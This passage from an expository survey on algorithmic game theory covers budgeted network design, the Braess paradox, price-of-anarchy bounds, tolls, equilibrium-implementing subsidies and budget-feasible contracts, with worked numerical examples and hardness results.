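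*Carbon Pricing in Traffic Networks* (2025) shows that even the followers' problem, finding an equilibrium, is PPAD-hard if groups of travellers have different travel times on the same road. This means it is at least as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general two-player game. Finding prices and an equilibrium that respect a given budget is also PPAD-hard.

### How a better road can slow everyone down

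In 1968, Dietrich Braess described a network in which an improvement makes travel slower. One unit of traffic can take either of two outer routes. Each has a congestible link, where the delay equals the flow, and a fixed link, where the delay is always 1. The congestible link comes first on one route and second on the other. A connecting link with conductance c lets travellers use both congestible links and avoid both fixed ones.

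If the connecting link is closed (c = 0), half the traffic takes each outer route and the delay is 1.5. Otherwise, let p be the flow on each outer route. The middle route then carries 1 − 2p, and each congestible link carries 1 − p. In equilibrium the outer and middle routes take equally long:

> (1 − p) + 1 = 2(1 − p) + (1 − 2p)/c.

This gives p = 1/(c + 2), and everyone's delay is

> 2 − p = 1.5 + c/(2(c + 2)).

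The delay rises with c and approaches 2. Suppose the connecting link starts out closed and the leader has one unit to spend.

| Use of one unit of budget | Delay for every traveller |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.50 |
| All on the connecting link | 1.67 |
| Half on each congestible link | 1.33 |
| All on one congestible link | 1.33 |

So a leader may do better by leaving money unspent than by spending it in the wrong place.

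Continuous network design changes the capacity of existing roads, and discrete network design adds or removes whole links. *Where Should Robotaxis Operate?* (2026) describes a mixed version and notes that planners often use the continuous problem as a tractable approximation of the discrete one.

### Dropping the equilibrium constraint

Bhaskar and colleagues first let the leader choose everyone's route as well as the spending. The total delay on a link that receives β is x²/(c + β) + bx, which is convex in x and β together, so standard methods solve this relaxed problem quickly. The leader then spends the money as planned and lets travellers choose their own routes. For affine delays, the resulting total delay is at most 4/3 of the lowest possible within the budget.

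The proof relies on the price of anarchy, which Roughgarden (2007), in *Selfish Routing and the Price of Anarchy*, describes as a quantitative measure of the inefficiency of selfish routing. It is the largest possible ratio between the total delay in equilibrium and the minimum total delay on the same network. For affine delays it is 4/3, and a short argument shows why it cannot be higher. Let f be the equilibrium flow on each link, g any other way of routing the same traffic, and T the total delay. If delays stayed at their equilibrium levels, rerouting traffic from f to g could not reduce the total, so

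> T(f) ≤ Σ (f/c + b)g = T(g) + Σ (f − g)g/c.

The product (f − g)g is at most f²/4, so the last sum is at most T(f)/4. Hence T(f) ≤ T(g) + T(f)/4, which gives T(f) ≤ (4/3)T(g).

The relaxed problem has at least as many options as the real one, so its minimum delay is no higher than the real problem's. Once the leader fixes the spending plan, the delay under selfish routing is at most 4/3 of that relaxed minimum.

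A small change to the Braess network shows that the loss can come close to this limit. Suppose each fixed link has a delay of 1.1, and the leader can spend its budget of 10 only on the connecting link, which is closed at first. If the leader spends nothing, the delay is 1.6. In the relaxed problem, the leader spends everything and sends about 8% of travellers over the connecting link, which lowers the average delay to about 1.596. But when travellers choose for themselves, they all take the connecting link and the delay rises to 2.1, about 31% more than if the leader had spent nothing. The leader could avoid this particular mistake by computing the equilibrium before spending any money.

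The guarantee is weaker when delays rise more steeply. If delays are polynomials of degree up to d, Bhaskar and colleagues obtain a ratio that grows in proportion to d/log d. Traffic models often use a formula from the US Bureau of Public Roads in which delay rises with the fourth power of flow. For this formula, the general bound in Gairing, Harks and Klimm (2013), *Complexity and Approximation of the Continuous Network Design Problem*, is about 2.15.

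### Why no fast algorithm beats 4/3

Bhaskar and colleagues prove that guaranteeing any ratio below 4/3 is NP-hard, even for affine delays and a single origin and destination. They start from the NP-complete problem of deciding whether a one-way network contains two routes, one from s₁ to t₁ and one from s₂ to t₂, that share no junction. They add links at both ends so that each route has one congestible link and one link with a delay of at least 1, as in the Braess network.

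If two separate routes exist, the leader can build only those and achieve a delay of 3/2. If every such pair of routes shares a junction, that junction works like Braess's connecting link, and the delay is at least 2 whatever the leader builds. An algorithm with an approximation ratio below 4/3 could distinguish these cases.

The budget in this proof is unlimited, so the difficulty is deciding which links to leave unbuilt. The proof also requires two congestible links that the leader cannot improve. Gairing and colleagues prove the same limit with separate budgets for particular links, but leave open whether it holds under a single overall budget in their version of the problem.

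### Parallel roads, series and combinations

The leader can do better on simpler networks. Bhaskar and colleagues find the optimum in polynomial time when the network consists of separate parallel paths with affine delays. As long as all the paths carry traffic, any spending plan that meets the first-order conditions is optimal, even though the delay is not always a convex function of the plan. The algorithm starts with a target delay, computes the cheapest way to reach it, and adjusts the target until the cost matches the budget. A further step determines which paths are in use.

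If each path is a single link, some optimal plan spends the whole budget on one link. When all links carry traffic, the delay is

> L = (demand + Σ cb)/Σ c,

and the first unit of money should go to the link with the largest value of L − b multiplied by the conductance that a unit buys. Suppose three units of traffic share a short road with b = 0 and a long road with b = 1. Both have a conductance of 1, and a unit of money adds 1 to the conductance of the short road but 3 to that of the long one.

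| Budget | Delay if all goes to the short road | Delay if all goes to the long road |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.60 | 1.57 |
| 2/3 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 1 | 1.33 | 1.40 |

The best plan switches from the long road to the short one at a budget of 2/3. At that point the shadow price, measured as the reduction in delay per unit of money, jumps from about 0.38 to 0.56. As with projects A and B, some budgets therefore have no matching price: a leader who pays a price for each unit of spending instead of facing a cap would never spend between about 0.51 and 0.89.

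These jumps make the problem NP-hard when several pairs of parallel links are connected in series. Bhaskar and colleagues choose the numbers so that each pair i has two attractive spending levels, αᵢ and αᵢ + vᵢ. The budget covers every αᵢ plus half the sum of the vᵢ. To reach the lowest conceivable delay, the leader must find a set of pairs whose vᵢ add up to exactly half the total, which is the NP-complete partition problem. The difficulty in this network comes from the hard cap on spending. If the leader instead paid 1 for each unit of spending, it could optimise each pair separately, and both levels would be equally good.

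This hardness is mild because it depends on numbers with many digits, as in the knapsack problem. For any network built by joining smaller ones in series or in parallel, Bhaskar and colleagues give an algorithm that gets within any chosen percentage of the optimum, in time that grows polynomially as the percentage shrinks. It divides the traffic and the budget into small equal portions and combines the best results for each part of the network. The resulting routing is not an exact equilibrium, but in these networks the equilibrium travel time is never longer than that of the slowest used route under any other routing. For the same reason, improving a road in such a network never increases the delay. The Braess network is not of this type because of its connecting link.

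### Paying for capacity without a cap

Gairing and colleagues study a leader who starts with no roads and minimises total delay plus construction cost, with no cap on spending. Suppose a link with capacity z has delay x/z when its flow is x, and each unit of capacity costs 1. The best capacity is then x, which makes the total cost 2x, or 2 per unit of traffic however much there is. Other links also have a constant cost per unit of traffic, so a leader who could direct traffic would send everyone along the cheapest route, which a shortest-path calculation would find.

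If all travellers have the same destination, these cheapest routes can form a tree. The leader builds only this tree, so each traveller has a single route and the plan is an equilibrium. Gairing and colleagues credit Marcotte with showing in 1986 that the relaxed problem reduces to shortest paths. This reduction means the common-destination case can be solved exactly in polynomial time.

With several destinations, a road built for one group may become a shortcut for another. The problem is then APX-hard even for affine delays, so unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a ratio below some constant greater than 1. The proof rules out only ratios below about 1.00002, so algorithms much better than the known ones may exist.

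The paper's best guarantee for affine delays, 49/41 (about 1.195), comes from running two algorithms and keeping the better result. The first, also due to Marcotte, solves the relaxed problem and then halves the capacity of every link. This doubles the congestion part of each delay, so travellers feel the full cost of the congestion they cause and choose the planned routes on their own. In the relaxed solution, congestion and construction each cost D. Halving the capacities raises their combined cost from 2D to 2D + D/2, so the total cost rises by at most a quarter. The second algorithm multiplies all capacities by a common factor and lets travellers find a new equilibrium. For the fourth-power formula, the combined guarantee is about 1.42.

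The 49/41 ratio applies to delay plus spending and the 4/3 ratio to delay alone, so the two are not directly comparable. Halving the capacities only makes sense because the money saved counts in the objective. Under a hard budget cap, halving them would increase congestion, and the savings would have no value.

Bhaskar and colleagues conclude from the exact result for a single destination that their problem is harder. But their problem differs in having both a budget cap and existing roads. The cap cannot explain the 4/3 barrier, since the budget in that proof is unlimited, and replacing the budget with a tiny price on spending would leave the problem just as hard. The series example better isolates the effect of the cap, and an algorithm can solve that case to any desired precision. So existing roads that the leader cannot change seem to be the more serious obstacle.

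### Closing roads and charging tolls

A leader with little money might close a road or charge a toll instead. In the Braess network with a connecting link that takes no time, the equilibrium delay is 2, and closing that link reduces it to 1.5. For affine delays, closing roads never reduces the delay by more than a factor of 4/3. Roughgarden proved that finding closures with a guaranteed ratio below 4/3 is NP-hard, so no fast algorithm has a better worst-case guarantee than leaving every road open. For general delay functions, the largest possible reduction factor and the best ratio a fast algorithm can guarantee both rise to n/2, where n is the number of junctions. Gairing and colleagues point out that continuous design is much easier to approximate, with a ratio of 9/5 for all convex delays.

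Whether tolls work better depends on what happens to the money. *How Much Can Taxes Help Selfish Routing?* (Cole, Dodis and Roughgarden, 2005) compares tolls that travellers get back, for example as equal refunds, with tolls that are a pure loss to them.

| Toll in the Braess network with a free connecting link | Delay | Toll paid | Total loss if tolls are returned | Total loss if they are not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
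| None | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 1/2 on the connecting link | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 1/2 on each congestible link | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 |

The last row shows marginal-cost tolls, which charge travellers for the delay they cause to others. These tolls always produce the routing with the lowest total delay, so if the leader returns the money, they remove the inefficiency completely. Like the conditional promise in the stag hunt, the toll on the connecting link changes behaviour although nobody pays it.

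If toll revenue is not returned to travellers, marginal-cost tolls never help them when delays are affine. Such tolls have the same effect as doubling the part of each delay that depends on traffic. Half the traffic would then face the same costs as all the traffic does without tolls, and adding the other half cannot lower those costs. Cole and colleagues also prove that, for affine delays, the best tolls do no better than the best road closures, and that guaranteeing a ratio below 4/3 is again NP-hard. With other delay functions, tolls can beat the best closures by a factor of up to n/2.

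Most of these results assume that the leader knows the demand. *Improving the Price of Anarchy for Selfish Routing via Coordination Mechanisms* (2012) considers a designer who must change the delays before learning how much traffic there will be. One of its strategies limits a road's capacity to a threshold instead of closing the road.

### Later guarantees

More recent guarantees mostly concern tolls and information rather than construction budgets. Paccagnan and Gairing (2021), in *In Congestion Games, Taxes Achieve Optimal Approximation*, study games in which each player is large enough to affect congestion. They show that efficiently computable taxes match the best approximation ratio that any polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee. *Can Taxes Improve Congestion on All Networks?* (2019) considers tolls set without knowledge of the network, for drivers who differ in their sensitivity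 to prices. It finds that a generalised marginal-cost toll modestly reduces worst-case congestion on parallel roads.

*Endogenous Information in Routing Games* (2026) models a leader whose budget limits influence rather than spending. The leader makes some routes more salient to travellers than others, and the budget limits the ratio between the largest and smallest salience weights. For parallel routes, the paper reduces the leader's problem to a search over a single number. The best design equalises the marginal social cost of the routes, except where the limit on salience prevents this.

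Other work looks for networks where the Braess paradox cannot occur. Checking whether a network suffers from the paradox is NP-hard, but a planner can instead check whether its layout is vulnerable, meaning that some choice of delays would produce the paradox. *An Incremental Algorithm for Checking the Possibility of Braess Paradox* (2026) explains that a layout that is not vulnerable is immune at every level of demand. Its companion, *A Decremental Algorithm for Checking the Possibility of Braess Paradox* (2026), studies the same question for networks that change over time. A planner could use such a check to confirm that improvements will not backfire, but not to choose which ones to buy.

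All the ratios above also assume steady traffic. *Nash Flows Over Time with Tolls* (Rosner, Schröder and Vargas Koch, 2025) models the queues that form when traffic exceeds a road's capacity. With tolls, different equilibria can have different costs, and traffic may not settle into a steady state, so a leader could not rely on a single predicted delay for each design.

Algorithms with approximation guarantees have had little effect on how textbooks teach road planning. *Transportation Network Analysis, Volume I* (2025) describes solution methods for the network design problem as almost entirely heuristic. Researchers still test new gradient methods on the Braess network, as in *Achieving Hierarchy-Free Approximation for Bilevel Programs With Equilibrium Constraints* (2023).

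## Subsidies that make a good outcome an equilibrium

A leader who cannot build roads or charge tolls may still be able to pay players for choosing certain actions. The cost depends on whether the outcome the leader wants is already an equilibrium. If it is, promises may be enough, but otherwise the leader has to make up what the players lose by staying with it.

### The price of a single outcome

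Monderer and Tennenholtz call a set of promised payments a k-implementation if players who avoid dominated actions are certain to produce an outcome the leader wants, and the leader then pays at most k. For a single outcome z, the smallest possible k is

> k(z) = the sum, over all players, of the most each could gain by leaving z alone.

In the proof, the leader promises player i a payment only for playing their action in z. The payment equals player i's best possible payoff against the others' actions minus their payoff from following z, plus a small bonus if anyone else deviates from z. Following z is then never worse than any alternative, and it is strictly better whenever someone else deviates, so it is dominant. When everyone follows z, no bonus is due, and the leader pays each player exactly what that player could have gained by deviating, which is the smallest payment that keeps them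 from doing so.

In a Nash equilibrium nobody can gain by leaving alone, so the price is zero. Any other outcome has a positive price. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, where cooperating lowers a player's payoff by 1 whatever the other does, the prices are:

| Outcome | Welfare, not counting payments | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Both defect | 2 | 0 |
| One cooperates | 4 | 1 |
| Both cooperate | 6 | 2 |

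A leader with a budget can compute the price of every outcome and choose the best one it can afford, which takes little more work than reading the payoff table. With a budget of 1.5, it gets a welfare of 4 and has 0.5 left over. Accepting any of several outcomes can be cheaper than insisting on one. However, Monderer and Tennenholtz prove that it is NP-hard, even with two players, to decide whether a given budget is enough to keep the players within a set of acceptable outcomes.

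### What free promises require

The price of zero holds if nobody plays a dominated action, but the leader may owe a large amount if somebody does. For games with payoffs between 0 and 1, Zhang and colleagues use a simple version of the rule: whenever somebody leaves the equilibrium, the leader pays 1 to each player who stayed. With 100 players, one player's mistake costs the leader 99, so a leader who expects to pay nothing may still need a large reserve to make its promises believable.

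The leader also has to observe what the players did, which is a problem for mixed equilibria because the leader sees each player's action but not the randomization that produced it. Monderer and Tennenholtz solve this by having a device recommend actions to the players, and show that every correlated equilibrium then has a price of zero.

Private information is harder to deal with. In one of their examples, a player should choose "up" or "down" depending on a signal the leader cannot see. If the leader promises x for up and y for down, up is dominant after one signal only if x is at least y + 7, and down is dominant after the other only if x is at most y − 1. No promise satisfies both conditions, however much money the leader has. Subsidies can still work in some cases, including for some equilibria of Vickrey–Clarke–Groves auctions, in which each bidder pays for the loss their presence causes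 the others.

### Sharing the cost of a network

The leader often subsidises a shared facility instead of paying individual players. In *Enforcing efficient equilibria in network design games via subsidies*, Augustine, Caragiannis and colleagues (2018) study users who all need a connection to the same point and split the cost of each link equally among those who use it. The leader wants the cheapest network that connects everyone, counting its own share of the cost, so a subsidy changes who pays for a link without reducing the link's cost.

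Suppose ten houses and a telephone exchange stand in a ring, a link between any two neighbours costs 1, and the houses that use a link split its cost equally. Ten of the eleven links are enough to connect every house to the exchange. If the plan leaves out one of the two links at the exchange, the house at the far end pays 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/10, or about 2.93, so it would rather build the missing link for 1.

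A subsidy of 1 on a link with a single user saves that user 1, while the same subsidy on a link with five users saves each of them only 1/5. The leader should therefore subsidise the farthest links first. Paying for the three farthest links and 0.38 of the fourth reduces the far house's bill to 1, so it has no reason to leave. This subsidy costs 3.38, or 34% of the network's cost. In a ring of n houses where the leader pays for the k farthest links, the far house still owes about ln(n/k), which equals 1 when k is n/e. The subsidised share of the cost therefore approaches 1/e, or about 37%, as n grows. Augustine and colleagues prove that 37% is enough to stabilise any cheapest network of this kind, so long rings are the worst case.

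Paying the houses would cost less than subsidising the links. Only the two farthest houses would gain by leaving (1.93 and 0.43), so the price formula gives a total of 2.36, compared with 3.38 for link subsidies. With 100 houses, the totals are about 11.4 for individual payments and 36.5 for link subsidies. Link subsidies are wasteful because they also reduce the bills of houses that would stay anyway. But individual payments require the leader to treat neighbours differently and to promise to pay more if others leave.

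In this ring, the leader can also avoid subsidies by leaving out a link halfway round. Two branches of five houses each then lead to the exchange, and the total cost is still 10. The last house on each branch pays 2.28, less than the 2.45 it would pay to join the other branch.

So choosing the right network can save more than choosing the right subsidies, but it is also harder. For a given network, a linear program finds the cheapest subsidies in polynomial time. Deciding whether any of the cheapest networks is stable without subsidies is NP-hard. The proof starts from the problem of packing items into k bins of capacity C so that every bin is exactly full. Each bin becomes a shared path with a bypass, and the user at the end of the path prefers the bypass unless at least C others share the path. Each item becomes a group of users who must all join the same path. These groups contain only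 kC users, so the network is stable only if every path gets exactly C of them.

Augustine and colleagues also prove that, for a given subsidy budget, it is NP-hard to find a network whose cost is within a factor of 571/570 of the cheapest one that the subsidies can stabilise. This hardness result is weak, because it does not rule out a fast algorithm that always comes within 0.2% of the optimum.

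The rules for paying subsidies matter more. If the leader must pay for each link in full or not at all, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the smallest sufficient subsidy for a given network within any factor, unless P = NP. Under this all-or-nothing rule, some networks need subsidies of 61% of their cost. In the ring of ten houses, the rule raises the subsidy only from 3.38 to 4.

### Choosing whom to subsidise

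A link subsidy makes the planned network an equilibrium, but worse equilibria may remain. In *Subsidy Design for Better Social Outcomes*, Balcan, Pozzi and Sharma (2024) look for subsidies that remove these worse equilibria. The researchers add the leader's payments back into the social cost, so handing out money does not by itself count as an improvement.

In the main example, two agents each maintain one component of a system that works only if both components do. A system failure costs each agent 1. An unrepaired component works with probability 1/2. A repair costs the component's owner 0.3 and always succeeds.

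| | Agent 2 does nothing | Agent 2 repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 does nothing | 0.75, 0.75 | 0.5, 0.8 |
| Agent 1 repairs | 0.8, 0.5 | 0.3, 0.3 |

The entries are expected costs. As in the stag hunt, it is an equilibrium for both agents to repair and also for neither to repair. An agent who expects the other to do nothing loses 0.05 by repairing, so a subsidy just above 0.05 is enough to make one agent repair, and the other then repairs without a subsidy. If agent 2's repair cost were 0.4, persuading agent 2 first would take a subsidy just above 0.15, so the leader should pay agent 1.

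The gain can be far larger than the subsidy. If each component works with probability 0.1 and a repair costs 0.1, a subsidy just above 0.01 reduces the worst equilibrium's total cost from 1.98 to 0.2. For systems that need all n components, Balcan and colleagues show that the ratio of the worst equilibrium's cost to the optimal cost can grow exponentially with n.

Subsidies are less effective when the agents want to free-ride. Suppose components again work with probability 1/2 but a repair costs 0.6. Each agent now prefers to do nothing even if the other repairs, although repairing both components would lower the total cost from 1.5 to 1.2. A leader who subsidises repairs unconditionally must spend just over 0.45, with about 0.35 to make one agent repair whatever the other does and 0.1 to make the other repair too. Payments that depend on both agents' actions would reduce the realised cost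 to about 0.2, the amount given by Monderer and Tennenholtz's formula.

Information can also create a bad equilibrium. Suppose the two components work with probabilities 0.4 and 0.1, and a repair costs 0.3. The only equilibrium is for both agents to repair. Agent 2 would repair even if agent 1 did nothing, since component 1 might be working anyway. If an inspection reveals that component 1 is broken, repairing component 2 alone is pointless. Doing nothing is then a second equilibrium, where each agent's cost is 1 instead of 0.3. Agents who foresee this may refuse a free inspection. A subsidy just above 0.2 to agent 1 removes the bad equilibrium.

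The same thing can happen when people share costs. Two commuters can share a bus that costs 5. Commuter 1 could travel alone for 4. Commuter 2 could go by bicycle or by car, one of which costs 2 and the other 6, but does not know which is cheaper. Both take the bus. If commuter 2 finds out, they leave the bus, and the total cost rises from 5 to 6. Balcan and colleagues propose a bus subsidy just above 3, which would keep commuter 2 on the bus even as its only passenger, but slightly more than 1 is enough. Commuter 1 then takes the bus whatever commuter 2 does, and commuter 2's half of the fare is below 2.

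These examples can be solved by hand, but Balcan and colleagues prove that with many agents, finding the smallest sufficient subsidy is NP-hard in both the maintenance and cost-sharing games, whether the aim is to remove bad equilibria or to keep information from doing harm. They suggest that a leader who faces many similar games, such as a government funding infrastructure in different counties, learn a subsidy from past games. The number of past games needed grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. The leader still has to solve the hard problem for those games, but can then apply the result to new ones, even without knowing their failure probabilities. If the games arrive one after another, the leader can do nearly as well on average as the best fixed subsidy in hindsight, provided that repair costs vary smoothly enough. Such guarantees are for average performance, so an individual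 county may still end up in a bad equilibrium.

### Games on a graph of states

*Equilibrium Design for Concurrent Games* (Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues, 2019) studies games that never end. The players' joint actions move a system from one state to the next, and each player wants the highest long-run average payoff. The leader attaches whole-number subsidies to states, and the subsidy for a state can differ between players. The leader aims to make the play meet a specification rather than to maximise welfare. For example, the specification might require that every request eventually gets an answer.

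Suppose a taxi driver earns 1 for each hour in the city centre and nothing in the suburbs, and the leader wants the driver to keep returning to the suburbs. With a subsidy of 1 per hour in the suburbs, the driver is indifferent, so returning regularly is one of several equilibria. With a subsidy of 2, the driver returns regularly in every equilibrium. The budget needed is therefore 1 for an optimistic leader and 2 for a pessimistic one.

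Here the budget caps the sum of the subsidies attached to all states, however often the players visit them. With a subsidy of 2, the driver moves to the suburbs, stays there, and collects 2 every hour. This uses only 2 of the budget, but the total paid out grows without limit. Such a budget makes sense if it represents a one-off investment that makes a state more attractive, but not if the leader pays out cash.

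| Language of the specification | Some equilibrium must meet it | Every equilibrium must meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Linear temporal logic (LTL) | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| GR(1), a restricted form of LTL | NP-complete | Σ2p-complete |

The table shows how hard it is to decide whether a budget is large enough. LTL can express general statements about the order of events. GR(1) covers statements of the form "if these things keep happening, those things will keep happening too". PSPACE contains the problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, including everything in NP and Σ2p.

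For GR(1) specifications, pessimism raises the problem's complexity by one level of the polynomial hierarchy. An optimistic leader only needs to find a subsidy scheme and one suitable path of play. To check that the path is an equilibrium, the leader computes the most that each player could earn by deviating if all the others tried to punish them. A pessimistic leader has to rule out every equilibrium path that violates the specification. With full LTL, the optimistic and pessimistic problems have the same complexity, because checking the specification is already PSPACE-hard.

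### Paying players who are still learning

All these results assume that players reach an equilibrium or at least avoid dominated actions. Zhang and colleagues assume only that players who repeat a game for T rounds have vanishing regret. This means that each player's total shortfall against the best fixed strategy in hindsight, including the leader's payments, grows more slowly than T. For many standard learning algorithms, it grows like √T.

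The leader chooses a target equilibrium and adds a bonus to Monderer and Tennenholtz's promised payments. If the game's payoffs lie between 0 and 1, the leader pays each player who follows the target a small amount α in every round, plus 1 if anyone else deviates. Following the target then earns a player at least α more than deviating, whatever the others do, so each deviation adds at least α to the player's regret. A player whose regret is at most R can therefore deviate at most R/α times.

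With n players, the average payment to each is therefore at most about

> α + nR/(αT).

The first term is the bonus, and the second is the compensation for other players' deviations. A smaller bonus leaves more room for deviations, and the best compromise is an α of about √(nR/T). With this α, if R is √T, both terms shrink in proportion to T^(−1/4).

The per-round bounds shrink slowly. For two players with a regret of at most √T, the theorem bounds the average payment to each player at about 0.18 per round after a million rounds, with the players off target in at most 9% of rounds. After 16 million rounds, both figures are half as large, but the bound on total payments to each player has grown from about 180,000 to 1.4 million.

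The leader can do better if, as in the stag hunt, every player would lose at least a fixed amount γ by being the only one to leave the target. It can then drop the bonus and promise to pay 1 + γ to players who stay at the target when others deviate. The same counting argument limits each player to R/γ deviations, so total payments grow only like √T.

### Why a fixed total budget fails

Even in that favourable case, the total unavoidably keeps growing. Zhang and colleagues show this with players in a coordination game who stay at the bad equilibrium whenever the leader's offers allow it. To break that equilibrium, the leader has to offer some player more than 1/2 for leaving. The players then play the outcome that earns this payment, and return to the bad equilibrium once the offer ends. A leader with a total budget of B can afford this fewer than 2B times. The players behave this way only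 after the first B² rounds, when their permitted regret of 2√T is large enough to cover all these detours.

By the same argument, these players spend at most about B² + 2B rounds at the good equilibrium, so keeping them there for most of T rounds takes a budget B of at least about √T. The budget grows at the same rate in the favourable case.

This is consistent with Monderer and Tennenholtz's price of zero, because their players rule out dominated actions before the game begins. Learners with vanishing regret deviate in an ever smaller share of rounds, but the total number of deviations can still grow without limit, and each one can trigger payments to everyone who stayed on target.

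The impossibility result covers the worst behaviour consistent with vanishing regret, including that of players who keep deviating and so keep drawing payments from the leader. Learners who stopped deviating for good after 1,000 rounds would cost the leader only a limited sum under the scheme without a bonus. But a leader who knows only that the players' regret vanishes cannot assume that they will stop.

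### When the leader sees only the path of play

In games where players move in turn, a strategy also specifies what a player would do in situations that never arise. If the leader can observe complete strategies, as it might with software agents that submit their code, a constant cap on each round's payments is still enough, and the average again falls like T^(−1/4). If the leader sees only the moves players actually make, no constant cap works for all games.

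Zhang and colleagues prove this with an n-player version of the stag hunt. In each round, one of n + 1 equally likely cases occurs. In n of them, only one player chooses, earning 1/2 for hare and nothing for stag. In the remaining case, the players choose one after another, starting with a random player. If anyone chooses hare, the round ends and everyone earns nothing, but if all choose stag, each earns 1. Players don't know which case they are in when they choose.

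Suppose everyone currently chooses hare, and the leader wants player 1 to switch. If the leader paid player 1 for choosing stag alone, it would have to keep paying after everyone had switched, so the average payment would never fall to zero. It could instead pay player 1 for choosing stag just before someone else chooses hare. The leader can see this only when the group case comes up and player 1 moves first, because otherwise another player ends the round before player 1 moves. This happens with probability 1/(n(n + 1)), while choosing hare is worth 1/(2(n + 1)) to player 1 on average, so the payment has to exceed n/2. With 100 players, that is more than 50 times the highest payoff in the game.

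Steering is possible if the cap on payments can grow with the number of rounds, T. In each round, the leader pays everyone a small bonus if nobody visibly deviates, and otherwise pays a large amount P to each player who did not deviate. The cap P grows like T^(1/8), and the bound on the average payment falls like T^(−1/8). Halving that bound therefore takes 256 times as many rounds and doubles the largest payment the leader must be able to make in a single round, so a leader can run out of cash even when the average payment is low.

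Payments alone cannot steer players to every equilibrium. If the leader's preferred equilibrium requires players to randomise, they may keep playing a different equilibrium without regret. Zhang and colleagues prove that in such cases the leader must also give advice. By adding private recommendations to the payments, the leader can steer players to any correlated equilibrium at the same rates as before.

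The leader can also search for the best equilibrium while steering if it sees the players' full strategies, but the guaranteed rate then slows to T^(−1/6). Zhang and colleagues leave open whether the leader can do this in sequential games when it sees only the path of play.

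## Contracts for hidden effort under a budget

The subsidies in the previous section depend on the players' observed actions, but many leaders see only the result. *Budget-Feasible Contracts* (Feldman, Gal-Tzur and colleagues, 2025) studies whom such a leader should pay, and how much, on a limited budget. One example is a hospital that hires people online to label a large data set and cannot tell who worked carefully.

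### From payments to teams

Each follower, or agent, either works at a cost of cᵢ or shirks at no cost. If the agents in team T work, the project succeeds with probability f(T). Success is worth 1 to the leader and failure 0. The leader cannot observe effort, so it can only promise to pay agent i an amount αᵢ if the project succeeds.

When the whole team works, agent i expects αᵢf(T) − cᵢ. By shirking, agent i would save the cost and still collect αᵢ whenever the others succeeded on their own. Working is therefore a best response if

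> αᵢ ≥ cᵢ / (f(T) − f(T without i)).

The denominator is agent i's marginal contribution. Agents whose work makes little difference are expensive, because they would collect nearly as often without working. The cheapest way to get team T to work is to promise each member exactly this minimum and everyone else nothing. If p(T) is the sum of these minimums, the two-level problem reduces to choosing a team:

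> choose T to maximise f(T) − Σ cᵢ, summed over the agents in T
> subject to: p(T) ≤ B.

The objective is social welfare, which counts the leader's reward as well as the agents' payoffs, so the payments cancel out. The budget B is at most 1, the value of success. It caps the promised payments, which are the most the leader could have to pay.

Suppose three agents add 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2 to the success probability, regardless of who else works, and their effort costs are 0.08, 0.09 and 0.02. To be willing to work, they need payments of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1 on success.

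| Agents who work | Payments promised | Success probability | Welfare | Leader's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.53 | 0.35 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.71 | 0.36 |

With a budget of 0.3, a leader who wants the highest welfare hires agents 1 and 3. With a budget of 0.5, the leader replaces agent 3 with agent 2, even though agent 3 is the best value for money. With a budget of 0.6, the leader hires all three agents.

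A leader who wants the highest profit hires only agents 1 and 3, even with a budget of 0.6. Adding agent 2 would raise welfare by 0.21 but raise the agents' combined surplus by 0.27, so the leader's profit would fall by 0.06. The leader would owe agent 2 a payment of 0.3 after every success, including those that agents 1 and 3 would have achieved alone.

Because contributions add up here, finding the team with the highest welfare is again the knapsack problem. Each agent uses up cᵢ divided by their contribution from the budget, and adds their contribution minus cᵢ to welfare. A fast algorithm can get within any chosen percentage of the optimum.

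### Overlapping contributions

Agents' contributions often overlap, which makes large teams expensive. *Combinatorial Contract Design* (Feldman, 2025) gives an example in which either of two agents alone succeeds with probability 0.5, and both together succeed with probability 0.75. Effort costs each agent 0.25. An agent working alone must be promised 0.5 if the project succeeds. If both work, each adds only 0.25 to the probability of success and must be promised 1, so the leader would have to promise 2 in total, twice what success is worth.

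If the costs were 0.2, welfare would be higher with both agents working (0.35) than with one (0.30), but the payments would total 1.6. Aharoni, Hoefer and Talgam-Cohen (2025), in *Welfare and Beyond in Multi-Agent Contracts*, note that this difficulty does not arise with a single agent. The leader can promise that agent the entire reward, and the agent then chooses the effort that maximises welfare.

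The reward function f is submodular if an agent's marginal contribution never grows when others join the team. The broader class XOS contains every function that is the maximum of several additive functions. Suppose a project has a large and a small form, and the leader uses whichever gives the team the larger total contribution. In the large form, agents 1, 2 and 3 contribute 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. In the small form, only agent 3 contributes, adding 0.4. Agents 1 and 2 each have a cost of 0.1, and agent 3 has a cost of zero.

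If all three agents work, success is certain, and agents 1 and 2 need payments of 0.25 each. Without agent 2, the success probability is 0.6, compared with 0.4 when agent 3 works alone. Agent 1 then adds only 0.2 and needs a payment of 0.5, so dropping agent 2 saves the leader nothing. With submodular rewards, by contrast, dropping a member never raises the payments the others need.

### Shrinking a team to fit the budget

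For both submodular and XOS rewards, Feldman and colleagues give polynomial-time algorithms whose welfare is within a constant factor of the best that the budget allows. The function f has a value for each of 2ⁿ teams, so the algorithms query f instead of reading it in full. For submodular rewards, the algorithm needs only value queries, which return the success probability of a given team. For XOS rewards, it also needs demand queries, which return the best team when each agent has a given price.

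The main step shrinks a team. Let P be the team's total payments and M a whole number of at least 3. The algorithm sets aside every member who needs a payment above P/M. It adds the others to groups one by one, closing a group once its payments exceed P/M, so none of these groups needs more than 2P/M in total. If each member set aside counts as a group, there are at most M − 1 groups, and at least one of them achieves 1/(M − 1) of the original team's success probability.

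With M = 3, the algorithm returns either a single agent or a team that needs at most two thirds of the payments, and in both cases it keeps at least half the success probability. In the first example, it removes agent 2 and returns agents 1 and 3, who need half the full team's payments and achieve two thirds of its success probability. The guarantee is weaker for XOS rewards, which require a further step because the remaining agents' contributions may shrink.

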